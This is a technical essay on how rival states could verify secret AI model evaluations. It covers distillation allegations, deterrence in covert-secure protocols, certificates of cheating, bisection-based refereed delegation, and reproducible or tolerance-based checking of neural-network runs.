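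AI companies have recently provided a rough test. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude models for illicit distillation, which here means training a model on a competitor's outputs without permission. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted a Chinese industry expert who attributed the allegations to anxiety about American technological dominance. In September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) named all four companies and two more. The three US agencies thought that the Chinese government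 probably knew, and they described the campaigns as continuing.

By late November Chinese developers were slowing their model releases, but for other reasons. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delays to American limits on the use of overseas data centres and to technical blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

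The comparison with PVC security is loose. The companies were accused of breaking terms of service rather than a treaty, and they could dispute the facts because no certificate of cheating existed. Still, the public embarrassment of three companies in February doesn't seem to have ended the practice. A designer who assumes Uf = −90 for a state should have a penalty in mind other than bad publicity.

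### Whether anyone punishes the cheater

A certificate does not impose a penalty. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021) makes this point about PVC protocols, then assumes that a cheater who fails gets a payoff of zero. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers detection but does not specify the response. Arms control has long had the same gap. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection would deter a violator only if it feared consequences that outweighed its gains.

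In the 1961 essay that Roberts discusses, Iklé distinguished two military responses to cheating. A restorative response returns the injured state to the position it would have held without the agreement. Iklé doubted that this would deter much, since the cheater gains if nobody notices and otherwise ends up no worse off. A punitive response leaves the cheater worse off, but the injured state must accept higher defence spending and a more intense arms race.

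Returning to the situation before the agreement can be enough to deter cheating if the agreement is valuable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival states that have paused frontier AI development, either of which might secretly resume. In the main example, the pause is worth 2.5 to each state before monitoring costs, an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 to the state that attempts it, and the race that follows a detected breakout is worth 1.0. By the deterrence inequality, the chance of detection must be at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

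This assumes that the injured state would restart the race. In a harsher scenario, where racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, Gan finds that at the start of the pause the injured state would rather keep waiting. The cheater can work this out, so no amount of monitoring would deter it.

Punishing a cheater also risks retaliation. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China had warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that, as of mid-October, the United States had put no company on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, over distillation.

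A certificate could help win other states' support. Roberts recalls the "Yellow Rain" affair, in which the Reagan administration accused Moscow and its proxies of chemical and biological warfare in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Washington persuaded so few of its allies that many came to distrust American evidence in general. With a certificate, each ally could run Judgement itself. But Roberts also notes that governments may find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it, and a certificate would end that argument without making them more willing to act.

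### Repeated attempts and irreversible thefts

If the checks in different sessions are independent, the probability of catching a party at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − ε)^k

With ε = 0.1, the chance of being caught at least once is 10% for one attempt and 72% for twelve. A small ε may therefore deter cheating that is worthwhile only when repeated, such as lowering every monthly test score by a few points.

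A thief needs to succeed only once. In the stolen-weights example, with a prize of 10,000, a penalty of 90 and ε = 0.9, a thief who could keep trying would on average fail nine times before succeeding and incur 810 in penalties. Excluding the thief from all later tests after the first certificate would not deter it, because a single attempt would still have an expected value of 0.1 × 10,000 − 0.9 × 90 = 919. Its state could also send another institute afterwards, unless the public-key registry admitted only parties that both states had approved.

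No later penalty can recover copied weights or make exposed test items secret again. Under the strict definition, a cheater who fails learns nothing, and only failed attempts produce certificates, so the panel would receive proof only of attempts that did no harm.

A threat strong enough to make honesty the better choice may still leave the victim badly exposed if the other side miscalculates. At the 32% detection rate in Gan's example, a state that broke out anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring. Liu and colleagues instead reduce the gain from cheating, with a variant in which an undetected cheater learns at most one extra bit of the victim's input.

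### When to rely on deterrence

Deterrence has advantages for an evaluation between states. Using two or three copies takes far fewer resources than full prevention, and states that hope to keep testing each other's models risk losing that chance if they are caught cheating. Because framing an honest party is practically impossible, the states could also agree on a severe penalty with little fear of punishing the innocent, and could collect part of it in advance as a deposit.

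The weakness is that the designer has to know the cheater's payoffs, which the cheater has a strong incentive to hide. If the designer chooses two copies because the prize appears to be worth 10, but it is really worth 10,000, cheating becomes rational and succeeds half the time. The payoffs may also be split between parties. A company might bear the disgrace while its government keeps the stolen test items, in which case the company's reputation is a poor guide to what its government will risk.

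The choice of roles can remove the largest incentive to cheat. In Asharov and Orlandi's own protocol, one party prepares the copies and the other checks them. Only the party that prepares the copies can cheat with any chance of success, because the protocol has full malicious security against the checking party. If the company prepares the copies and the institute checks them, the institute cannot steal the weights through the protocol, however much they are worth. The deterrence factor then needs to be high enough to deter only the company, which might still try to read the test items or change the score.

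## How a certificate of cheating is built

Most two-party protocols that produce certificates of cheating run the agreed computation as a garbled circuit, an encrypted program that one party prepares and the other runs. In the invented case, the company would prepare the circuit and the institute would run it. The company's secret input is the model's weights, the institute's secret input is the test items and answer key, and the output is the score.

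### Garbled circuits and oblivious transfer

Any fixed calculation, including a test of a language model, can take the form of a circuit of simple gates that each turn two bits into one. To garble the circuit, the company picks two random keys for every wire, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. It then replaces each gate with four encrypted rows. An AND gate with input wires a and b and output wire c becomes:

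| a | b | a AND b | Encrypted row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | c₀, locked with a₀ and b₀ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | c₀, locked with a₀ and b₁ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | c₀, locked with a₁ and b₀ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | c₁, locked with a₁ and b₁ |

The institute receives only the last column, in shuffled order. It holds one key per input wire, say a₁ and b₀, so it can open only one row, which contains c₀. Because c₀ is a random string, the institute can't tell that it stands for 0. It can still use c₀ to open a row of the next gate. At the end, the institute uses a list from the company to translate the final keys into the score.

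The company can send the keys that encode its weights, because they look random too. The keys for the test items are harder to deliver. If the institute asked for the ones it needed, it would reveal the items. If the company sent both keys for every wire, the institute could run the circuit on any items it liked and learn much more about the model than one score.

Oblivious transfer solves this. The sender has two messages, and the receiver chooses one to receive. The sender doesn't learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the other. In a simple version, the institute sends two public keys but knows the private key for only one. The company encrypts the first message under the first key and the second under the second, so the institute can decrypt only one. To stop the institute from knowing both private keys, the company requires the two public keys to multiply to a number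 the company picked.

### The protocol of 2012

So far, the protocol is only secure if the company garbles the right circuit. It could instead garble one that always outputs 120, and the institute wouldn't notice, since every garbled circuit looks like random data. Asharov and Orlandi adapted an earlier protocol by Aumann and Lindell in which the company garbles λ copies and the institute inspects all but one. Their version runs roughly as follows:

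1. The company picks keys for the institute's input wires in every copy. The institute obtains the keys for its own bits through *signed* oblivious transfer, which also gives it the company's signature on what it receives.
2. The company garbles the λ copies, signs them and sends them.
3. The company commits to the keys for its own input wires and signs the commitments. It puts the two commitments for each wire in random order, so that opening one later doesn't show whether it stands for 0 or 1.
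4. The institute picks one copy at random to use for the real result. Through another signed transfer, it receives everything it needs to open the other copies. For the chosen copy, it receives only the keys that encode the weights.
5. The institute checks the opened copies. If they are all correct, it runs the remaining one.

Because the signed transfer in step 4 hides the institute's choice, the company can't escape through a detection-dependent abort.

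The checks in step 5 can expose three kinds of cheating, each with its own certificate. If an opened copy computes the wrong function, the certificate contains the signed copy and the signed random values used to generate it, and the adjudicator garbles the circuit again from those values and compares the result with the signed copy. If a commitment doesn't match its opening, the certificate contains both. If the company supplied a false key for one of the institute's input wires, the certificate contains the signed keys and the signed circuit, and the adjudicator confirms that the keys do not open the gate.

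### Why the signature covers the choice

In signed oblivious transfer, the company's signature covers both the message and the choice that led to it. If the signature didn't cover the choice, the company could escape blame for cheating.

In an example with two copies, the company has tampered with copy 1. The institute chooses one copy to use, and the company has to open the other. Opening copy 2 is harmless, but opening copy 1 would prove that the company cheated, so the company puts the opening of copy 2 in both slots of the transfer. If the institute asked to see copy 1, it now knows that something is wrong, but it can only show the panel a valid signature on a valid opening of copy 2. An honest company would have produced the same thing if the institute had chosen to use copy 1. If the signature also covers the choice, the company has signed "the institute uses copy 2, so here is the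 opening of copy 2". This message is enough to show that the company broke the protocol, which required it to open copy 1.

The company could also try to attach a valid signature to the harmless message and an invalid one to the incriminating message. The institute could then catch the company cheating but would have no proof that the panel could check. Ordinary oblivious transfer of signed messages therefore isn't enough. The transfer must guarantee to the institute that both signatures are valid, even though the institute sees only one.

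Signed transfer is difficult to get right. Asharov and Orlandi fixed a technical problem in their section on it after the conference version appeared, so anyone building the protocol should work from the full version of the paper.

### Learning a secret bit from a failure

The company can also attack the transfer of input keys in step 1, using what cryptographers call a selective-failure attack. To learn one bit of the test items, it supplies the correct key for 0 but random data in place of the key for 1. The institute continues as normal if the bit is 0, but if the bit is 1, it finds that its key doesn't work and stops. The company learns the bit by seeing whether the institute stops.

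The remedy is to split each input bit into m shares. The institute picks m − 1 of them at random and sets the last so that combining all m with ⊕ gives the real bit, and the circuit recombines them. With three shares, a secret 1 might become 0, 1 and 0. Any two of the three are random and reveal nothing about the secret, so the company has to guess all three. It guesses correctly with a chance of at most 1 in 4, and a failed guess leaves the institute with a signed false key.

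The deterrence factor of the whole protocol is then

ε = (1 − 1/λ)(1 − 2^(1−m))

Three copies and three shares give 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. Ten copies with three shares give only 67.5%, and adding shares makes the input longer. A longer input slows the 2012 protocol, which needs a fairly slow public-key operation for every input bit. If each of the 1,000 items were 500 characters long, the test would have 4 million bits, or 12 million after splitting. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (Kolesnikov and Malozemoff, 2015) made signed transfer compatible with OT extension, a standard shortcut that produces many transfers from a few slow ones.

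Certificates remained large. *Covert Security with Public Verifiability* (Hong, Katz and colleagues, 2019) later estimated that they took at least 128 bits per gate at the usual level of security. A circuit of a billion gates would therefore need a certificate of at least 16 gigabytes.

### Replaying a copy from its seed

Hong and colleagues removed signed transfer, input splitting and the large certificates by deriving all of a party's random choices in a copy from a seed. The seed is a short random string that a public function expands into as many random-looking bits as the party needs. Anyone who knows the company's seed and the messages the institute sent can work out every message an honest company would have sent in reply.

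Suppose the company and the institute agree on ten copies, and the company rigs copy 4 to report 120 correct answers whatever the model does.

1. The institute picks ten seeds of its own, one per copy, and sends the company a commitment to each.
2. The company picks ten seeds as well. For each copy, the two run an ordinary oblivious transfer in which the institute can take either the company's seed or an unrelated random string. The institute decides to use copy 7, so it takes the random string there and the seeds of the other nine.
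3. The company garbles each copy using that copy's seed. The institute then collects input keys by oblivious transfer. It asks for the keys that encode its real items only in copy 7, and enters all zeros everywhere else.
4. The company commits to each garbled circuit but doesn't send any of them yet.
5. The company signs a record of each copy and sends the ten signatures.
6. The institute replays the company's part in the nine copies whose seeds it holds. In copy 4, the commitment it calculates differs from the one the company signed, so it issues a certificate.

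If the nine copies had been correct, the institute would have revealed that it chose copy 7 and shown the random string to prove that it had not taken all ten seeds. This proof is needed because an institute with the seed of copy 7 could work out which keys stand for 0 and 1 and so read the company's weights. The company would then have sent the garbled circuit for copy 7 and the keys that encode its weights, and the institute would have run the circuit.

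The company's attempt fails nine times out of ten. It succeeds only if the institute chooses copy 4, in which case the institute gets a false score and no evidence. If the company rigged a second copy, the institute would always catch it, because only one copy stays closed. The company could refuse to sign in step 5, but it would have to decide before learning which copy the institute had chosen.

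Replaying also stops the selective-failure attack. The company's messages in the transfer of input keys depend on the seed too, so a false key in any of the nine opened copies shows up in step 6. The inputs therefore don't need to be split, and ε is 1 − 1/λ. Two copies are enough for ε = 1/2, while the older method needed three.

### What the adjudicator receives and runs

The certificate for copy 4 contains seven pieces of data:

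| In the certificate | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The copy number, 4 | Says which copy to replay |
| The transcript of the seed transfer | Contains the company's seed in encrypted form |
| Hashes of the messages in the transfer of input keys | Show what the company sent there |
| The company's commitment to the garbled circuit | Fixes the circuit that the company prepared |
| The company's signature | Ties the company to all of the above |
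| The institute's seed for copy 4 | Unlocks the company's seed |
| The value that opens the institute's commitment | Shows that the institute chose its seed before the run |

All this takes up 354 bytes, however large the circuit is. The panel runs an algorithm called Judge, which is Hong and colleagues' version of Judgement:

1. It recomputes the institute's commitment from the seed and checks that the company's signature covers it, together with the circuit and the rest of the record.
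2. It replays the institute's side of the seed transfer. If the institute's messages differ from those in the transcript, it rejects the certificate. Otherwise, it obtains the company's seed.
3. It uses both seeds to replay an honest run of copy 4, from the garbling to the company's commitment.
4. If everything matches the signed record, it rejects the certificate. If the commitment differs, the company is guilty. If only the messages differ, it finds the first one that does, and the company is guilty if it sent that message.

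The institute's seeds protect the company. Without them, a dishonest institute could send false messages in a copy and then blame the company for its strange replies, or put different messages in the certificate. Because the company signs the institute's commitment, the institute is tied to the seed it chose at the start, and the replay exposes any message that doesn't follow from that seed.

The certificate reveals nothing about the test items, because the institute entered zeros in every copy it opened. It also does not contain the weights, because an honest company enters them only after the checks, and only in the copy that stays closed. The panel needs to know the circuit, which is not in the certificate. The two states could deposit the circuit beforehand, or the program that generates it, which may be much shorter. They should also specify the exact software, because a version that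 used the random bits in a different order would produce different commitments, and the panel would convict an honest company.

A certificate can only prove cheating by the company, which prepares the copies. If the company suspects the institute of rewriting items after the test, it needs other evidence. A certificate also won't show that the company entered a weaker model, unless the circuit checks the model's weights against the company's commitment.

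At ε = 1/2, the protocol takes only 20–40% longer than the best semi-honest protocols based on garbled circuits, depending on the circuit's size and the network's speed. The overhead is probably this small, despite twice as many copies, because the company sends only one full garbled circuit. Garbled circuits are large, so sending just one means that traffic hardly grows. Hong and colleagues believed that theirs was the first PVC protocol to be implemented.

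### Limiting an undetected cheater to one bit

In the one case out of ten where the rigged copy stays closed, the institute has no protection. Adding copies is a poor remedy because raising ε from 90% to 99% takes a hundred copies instead of ten. Liu and colleagues instead limit the leak to one extra bit and stop an undetected cheater from falsifying the result, a guarantee they call robust PVC security.

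The construction builds on a technique called dual execution. The company garbles a circuit for the institute to run, and the institute garbles the same circuit for the company to run. They accept the score only if a secure comparison shows that the two results agree. A company that rigs its circuit to report 120 still has to run the institute's honest circuit, which gives the real score, so the comparison fails. But a cheater can learn one extra bit from whether the comparison fails. For example, the company might rig its circuit to give a wrong score only if item 17 mentions anthrax, and would then learn whether it does.

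Running the seed method once in each direction would double the work, so Liu and colleagues let the parties share most of the copies. For ε = 90%, the parties jointly create eleven seeds, and each learns ten of them without knowing which one the other is missing. If both are missing the same seed, they start again. Otherwise, both know nine of the seeds, so each can also use the copies it garbles from them to check the other's copies. Each party then runs the one copy from the other that it couldn't check.

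| Circuit operations at ε = 90% | Seed method | Robust version |
|---|---|---|
| Company garbles | 10 | 10 |
| Institute garbles | 9 | 10 |
| Company runs | 0 | 1 |
| Institute runs | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 22 |

Running a garbled circuit takes less work than preparing one, so the extra cost is below 10%.

Each party has to send a dummy in place of the copy whose seed it lacks. A cheater who recognised the dummy would know which of its own copies the other party was going to check, and could then refuse to sign. To prevent this, both parties lock their commitments in time-lock puzzles. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers. The parties sign while the puzzles are closed, and then open them. If one party refuses to open its puzzle, the other can solve it and still obtain a certificate.

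In an AI evaluation that uses this version, the institute also garbles circuits, which gives it a chance to cheat that it didn't have with the seed method. But it would learn only one bit per undetected attempt, so it could never copy the weights. A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters, for example, has 112 billion bits. The company probably loses less from this risk than the institute gains from a score that nobody can falsify.

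### More than two parties

An evaluation might involve a second institute, or an adjudicator that takes part in the computation. More parties make it harder to choose which copies to open, because if each secretly picks its own copies to check, together they might open every copy and leave none to use. An earlier design therefore had each party check fewer copies, which lowered ε to about (λ − 1)/(nλ) for n parties, or 30% with three parties and ten copies.

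In *Generic Compiler for Publicly Verifiable Covert Multi-Party Computation*, Faust, Hazay and colleagues restored the chance of catching a cheater to (λ − 1)/λ, or 90%. Their compiler, a recipe for converting one protocol into another, has the parties toss a shared coin to choose which copies to open. The parties lock the result and the seeds for the opened copies in time-lock puzzles before anyone can see them. If a party stops once it sees the result, the others can still solve the puzzles without it. The puzzles only have to stay unsolved for two rounds of messages, and nobody solves them unless someone stops.

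The compiler has two limitations. First, it only works on protocols without private inputs. It can secure the preparation phase of a computation, but the phase that uses the weights and test items needs full malicious security. Second, the known puzzles of this kind depend on a large number whose factors nobody must know, so the parties have to generate it together or trust someone else to do so.

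In *Efficient Compiler to Covert Security with Public Verifiability for Honest Majority MPC*, Attema, Dunning and colleagues avoid the puzzles by assuming that most of the parties are honest. They use publicly verifiable secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces that outsiders can check and that enough parties together can reassemble. If the parties are a company, an institute and an adjudicator, this means assuming that no two of them collude. States that already accept the adjudicator's rulings might accept that assumption too, but the scheme does not help when only the company and the institute take part.

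### How far this is from a frontier model

PVC security adds fairly little overhead to a semi-honest protocol, but semi-honest protocols are themselves far too slow for large language models.

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems for running language models and similar networks under cryptographic protection. Of these, 55 assume semi-honest parties and only four withstand malicious ones. The largest model run with conventional protection had 13 billion parameters, a record set in 2024, while the largest ordinary models have more than a trillion. *From Models to Services* (2026) also finds that most tests stop at models the size of BERT, a small language model from 2018.

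The closest match to the invented case is BumbleBee, a two-party system that hides both the input and the weights. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it needed 832 seconds and 5.6 gigabytes of traffic per token. At that speed, 1,000 one-token answers would take almost ten days. Das and colleagues project 2.3 hours per token for a model with 70 billion parameters and 13 hours for one with 405 billion. The same test on the larger model would take about a year and a half. These projections are rough, but even if they were ten times too high, the method would be impractical for answers of normal length.

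Faster hardware alone wouldn't solve this. *Comet* (2025) found that communication took more than 90% of the time when Llama2-7B needed over an hour to produce 16 tokens. Das and colleagues calculate that a 70-billion-parameter model would need at least 24 minutes per token just to send the data over an ordinary 100-megabit connection. Communication would slow two institutions in different countries more than two servers in one room.

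The faster systems rely on extra trust. According to Das and colleagues, SIGMA takes 23 to 38 seconds per token for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, not counting preparation, but a dealer first has to hand out 255 to 419 gigabytes of keys. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) ran smaller models 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as SIGMA, with keys 20–24% smaller. It still assumes a dealer, and it treats the weights as public by default, which would defeat the purpose here. An adjudicator could perhaps act as the dealer, but it would have to be trusted not to help either side.

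Full malicious security would add a further multiple. For example, in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026), switching a general-purpose system from semi-honest to malicious security multiplied the time by 3.2 and the traffic by 8.7 for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The 20–40% overhead of PVC security at ε = 1/2 is much smaller.

But that figure applies to garbled circuits, and most of the systems above use other techniques because garbled circuits handle multiplication inefficiently. *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (2025) tested garbled circuits on a network of just two layers. A language model with 7 billion parameters performs about 7 billion multiplications per token. If each multiplication takes 250 gates and each garbled gate takes 32 bytes, a single copy of the garbled circuit comes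 to roughly 56 terabytes per token, or 10,000 times BumbleBee's traffic.

Enclaves add far less overhead. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured less than 10% lower throughput and 20% higher latency for Llama2 models of up to 70 billion parameters in processor enclaves. For now, two parties who want to test a large model in secret have to trust a chip maker.

PVC protocols are already practical for smaller parts of an evaluation. Marking 1,000 multiple-choice answers against a secret answer key takes a few thousand gates, so ten garbled copies would take up a few megabytes at most. The certificate would cover errors in the marking, but it wouldn't show whether a company had entered answers its model never gave.

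For the model itself, the adjudicator would face the same obstacle as the parties. The certificate is only 354 bytes, but to check it the adjudicator would have to garble the whole disputed copy again, which is 56 terabytes per token.

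## How a judge can check a long computation without rerunning it

Faust, Hazay and colleagues (2022) observed in *Financially Backed Covert Security* that the judge in earlier PVC protocols generally had to replay an entire run. To check a certificate for a model with 7 billion parameters, the panel would have to garble 56 terabytes per token, which is more than any tribunal could handle.

A judge doesn't need to rerun most of the computation, because the two sides agree about most of it. If the judge can find the first point where they differ, only that point needs checking.

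### Finding the first disagreement

In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) turned this idea into a working system for ordinary Windows programs. A client with a weak computer gives the same task to several powerful servers, none of which it trusts. If they return different results, the client can use a bisection search to find the correct one, as long as at least one server is honest. This method is called refereed delegation.

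Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, describe the version for two parties:

1. Both parties treat the computation as a long series of small steps. Each step changes the machine's state, meaning everything in its memory, in a way that the previous state fully determines.
2. Each party can commit to the state after any step with the root of a Merkle tree over the memory.
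3. The parties agree on the root at the start but not on the root at the end. The judge asks both for the root at the halfway point. If the two match, the judge searches the second half, and otherwise the first half.
4. The judge keeps halving until one step is left. Both parties gave the same root before this step and different roots after it.
5. One party sends the few numbers that the step reads or overwrites, with their Merkle paths. The judge carries out the step, works out the new root and sees whether that party's claim was right.

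A computation of 2^50 steps, or about 10^15, is roughly what a model with 7 billion parameters needs to process 1,000 items of 80 tokens each. If a cheater falsifies step 700 trillion and every state after it, the search goes like this:

| Question | Judge compares the roots after step | Roots | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 563 trillion | Same | 563 to 1,126 trillion |
| 2 | 844 trillion | Different | 563 to 844 trillion |
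| 3 | 704 trillion | Different | 563 to 704 trillion |
| 4 | 633 trillion | Same | 633 to 704 trillion |
| … | … | … | … |
| 50 | A neighbour of step 700 trillion | | Step 700 trillion only |

The judge receives 100 roots of 32 bytes each, or 3,200 bytes, plus the data for the last step. A computer running a billion steps per second would need 13 days to rerun the whole computation. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one question.

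Lying about the roots in between doesn't help the cheater, because it only changes the step where the search ends. At that step, the cheater has accepted the honest party's state before the step and claimed a different state after it, so its claim about the step must be wrong. For the same reason, nobody can use the search to convict an honest party.

### Deposits and a judge that checks one message

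The search requires both parties to be able to run the whole computation. Neither can in the official test, because the company lacks the items and the institute lacks the weights. But the institute can replay the seed method's opened copies, which contain no real weights or items.

Faust and colleagues report that Zhu, Ding and Huang applied bisection to garbled circuits in 2019. Their protocol uses a strong form of oblivious transfer for the input keys, so a cheater can tamper only with the circuit itself. If the other party finds a fault, bisection narrows the dispute to one gate, which the judge recomputes. The circuit for the 7-billion-parameter model would have about 1.75 trillion gates per token. The panel could therefore settle a dispute by asking 41 questions and recomputing one gate, although the parties would still have to generate the 56 terabytes of garbled gates.

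Faust and colleagues extended the approach to protocols with many rounds of messages and added a financial penalty. Each party pays the judge a deposit before the protocol starts and gets it back unless the judge finds it guilty. They call this financially backed covert security. Its two financial conditions resemble accountability and defamation-freeness. If an honest party detects cheating, a cheater loses its deposit, and an honest party never loses its own, except with negligible probability.

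For this to work, each party's behaviour has to be fully predictable from its seed, its input and the messages it receives. In round k,

(stateₖ, messages sentₖ) = F(stateₖ₋₁, messages receivedₖ₋₁)

The parties exchange hashes of their states in every round. At the end they build one Merkle tree over the state hashes and another over the message hashes, and sign both roots. If the company sent a wrong message in round 40 of an opened copy, the institute's certificate would contain the company's state after round 39, the messages it received in that round and a hash of the wrong message, each with a path to a signed root. The judge computes F once on these inputs and checks the result against the hash. If the judge may also question the parties, a further search can reduce the judge's work to checking a single gate.

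The construction comes in three classes:

| Class | Secret inputs | What each party must hold | Judge questions the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Hashes of all messages | No |
| 2 | Yes | All messages in full | No |
| 3 | No | Only the messages it sent or received | Yes |

Secret inputs are possible only in class 2, where the parties share a full public transcript of their messages. When inputs are secret, a checker can replay only some of the parties and must take the others' messages from the transcript, so hashes of the messages are not enough. If the only parties are a company and an institute, both already receive every message, so the transcript requirement adds little more than signatures.

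In class 3, an honest party can look guilty. If A sends B a false number, B's next message to C will be wrong too, even though B followed the rules. The judge therefore takes up the earliest accusation. If the two parties disagree about what happened before it, the judge searches the message history for the first message on which they differ. A party that doesn't answer in time loses its deposit. Penalizing silence at this stage is safer than treating silence during the test as guilt, because the parties now reply directly to the judge, who can see which one didn't answer.

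Faust and colleagues wrote the class 3 judge as a smart contract, a program that moves money on a blockchain according to fixed rules. They tested it on a local copy of Ethereum, which charges for computation in units called gas, and converted the results to dollars at August 2021 prices. An honest run with three parties cost 533,000 gas, or about $71. The most expensive dispute cost 1.78 million gas ($239) when each round's calculation had 10 gates and 6.18 million ($828) when it had a trillion, so making the calculation a hundred billion times larger multiplied the cost by only about three and a half. Two states would probably rather have the panel hold the deposits than use a blockchain, but the panel's work would be just as small.

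With two parties, an honest run costs 465,000 gas, about the same as the 482,000 for the 2019 design. Faust and colleagues expect the older design to be cheaper in a dispute over a garbled circuit, because it searches only the circuit, while the newer one also searches the message history. The older design works only for two-party garbled circuits and lacks a formal security analysis. The company and the institute need only that case, so they might prefer the older design once someone proves it secure.

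### Searching a neural network

Cryptographic protocols are still too slow for large models, so applying the same search to an ordinary, unencrypted run would help. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this for two computers that run the same neural network. The paper comes from Gensyn, a company that builds tools for running AI on untrusted hardware. Verde's search looks for a disputed operator, such as one matrix multiplication, rather than a single machine instruction.

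When the task is training, the referee first finds the step at which the two runs diverged. Hashing the full state of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 15 seconds, so the computers save only some checkpoints and later rerun the disputed stretch in more detail. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they repeat less than 6% of the training. A test has no training steps, so the referee could look for the first item on which the runs differ.

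The referee then compares the two runs operator by operator. For each operator, both computers have recorded its type, its connections and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The first pair of records that differ can do so in three ways:

- If the operators or their connections differ, the referee checks which record matches the agreed design of the model.
- If the inputs differ, a Merkle path shows which input belongs to the committed weights, or the record of an earlier operator shows which one that operator produced.
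- If the inputs match and the outputs differ, the referee computes the operator itself. This takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

In the invented case, the alleged cheating would show up as a difference in inputs. If one computer had loaded a weaker model, the two runs would first differ in the hash of some weights, and only the hash from the committed model would have a valid Merkle path. The panel could decide the case without seeing any weights or doing any of the model's arithmetic.

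Arun and colleagues estimate that the total overhead is less than ten times the computation needed to run the program once. They estimate that a cryptographic proof, as of early 2025, takes 10,000 times that computation or more. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes a way to reduce the work further for generated text. A model has to produce its answer one token at a time, but a checker who already has the answer can test all the tokens in a single pass.

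### Why two honest chips disagree

The search fails if two honest computers can get different results, as often happens with neural networks. Computers store most of the values in a network with a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 is rounded back to 1000 each time, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different chips combine the pieces in different orders.

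One solution is to fix the order. Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library of reproducible operators. In a matrix multiplication, RepOps lets the chip compute the entries of the result in parallel, but adds up the products within each entry in a set sequence. The results then match bit for bit on different chips. The slowdown depends on the model and the chip:

| Task | Chip | Extra time with RepOps |
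|---|---|---|
| Running Llama-3.1-1B | A100 (40 GB) | 58% |
| Running Llama-3.1-1B | T4 | 218% |
| Running Llama-3.1-8B | A100 (80 GB) | 98% |

The published version handled only 32-bit arithmetic on a single graphics processor, but companies spread their largest models over many processors and use fewer bits. Gensyn has since released a packaged version that supports more than 40 open models, according to *Introducing REE* by Ortega, Decker and Boneville. Each run produces a receipt that ties the output to the model, prompt and settings. Anyone with the model can repeat the run and compare the outputs.

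*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead allows different chips and accepts any result within a tolerance set for each operator. It uses two kinds of tolerance. One is derived from theory and covers the rounding errors that the arithmetic could produce. The other is based on errors measured on four types of graphics processor, with a threefold safety margin. For language models, the measured errors are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical tolerances.

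With these tolerances, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, ran 0.3% slower than normal. A dispute over one of the four tested models took 11 to 13 rounds of halving and about 2 million gas. The challenger had to redo 0.39 to 1.24 times the work of one pass through the model.

### What a cheater can do within a tolerance

A tolerance gives a cheater room to falsify results slightly. Yao and colleagues tested how far this goes with an attacker who knows the model, the input and all the limits. The attacker adds a small error at each operator, keeps each one within its limit, and tunes them together so that the model picks a different next word or category. They tried targets ranging from near misses to very unlikely outputs. The highest success rates for any group of targets were:

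| Limit on each operator | BERT-large | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured on real chips, even if tripled | 0% | 0% |
| Theoretical, for errors that partly cancel out | 0% | 2.4% |
| Theoretical, for the worst possible case | 58.6% | 12.6% |

If the 2.4% rate applied to the invented test, the company could change about 24 of the 1,000 answers. That could bring a score of 210 below the limit of 200, but it would not matter much at a score of 120. The attacks changed only one word, and in a longer answer one changed word can alter everything after it. The zeros also come from one method of attack, with 1,250 attempts for each setting, so a better attack might still succeed.

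A tolerance helps far less if a company runs a weaker model or secretly rounds the weights. Yao and colleagues expect such changes to fall well outside even the theoretical limits.

The measured limits are stricter but harder to use, because the judge can't derive them from the rules of arithmetic. Instead, a committee has to rerun the disputed operator on its own chips and vote, and most of its members must be honest. An honest company could also exceed the limits by using a new chip or new software that nobody has measured. Yao and colleagues found no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs, but they recommend approving hardware and software in advance. Two states should probably list the approved versions in their agreement, along with a rule for choosing between two answers that the model rates almost equally.

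### Two rivals and a single check

Rival parties can also help a weak judge decide which of two models is more accurate. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) considers a verifier helped by two rival provers, at least one of whom is honest. In the paper's example, the models predict how proteins interact, and checking a prediction takes an expensive laboratory experiment.

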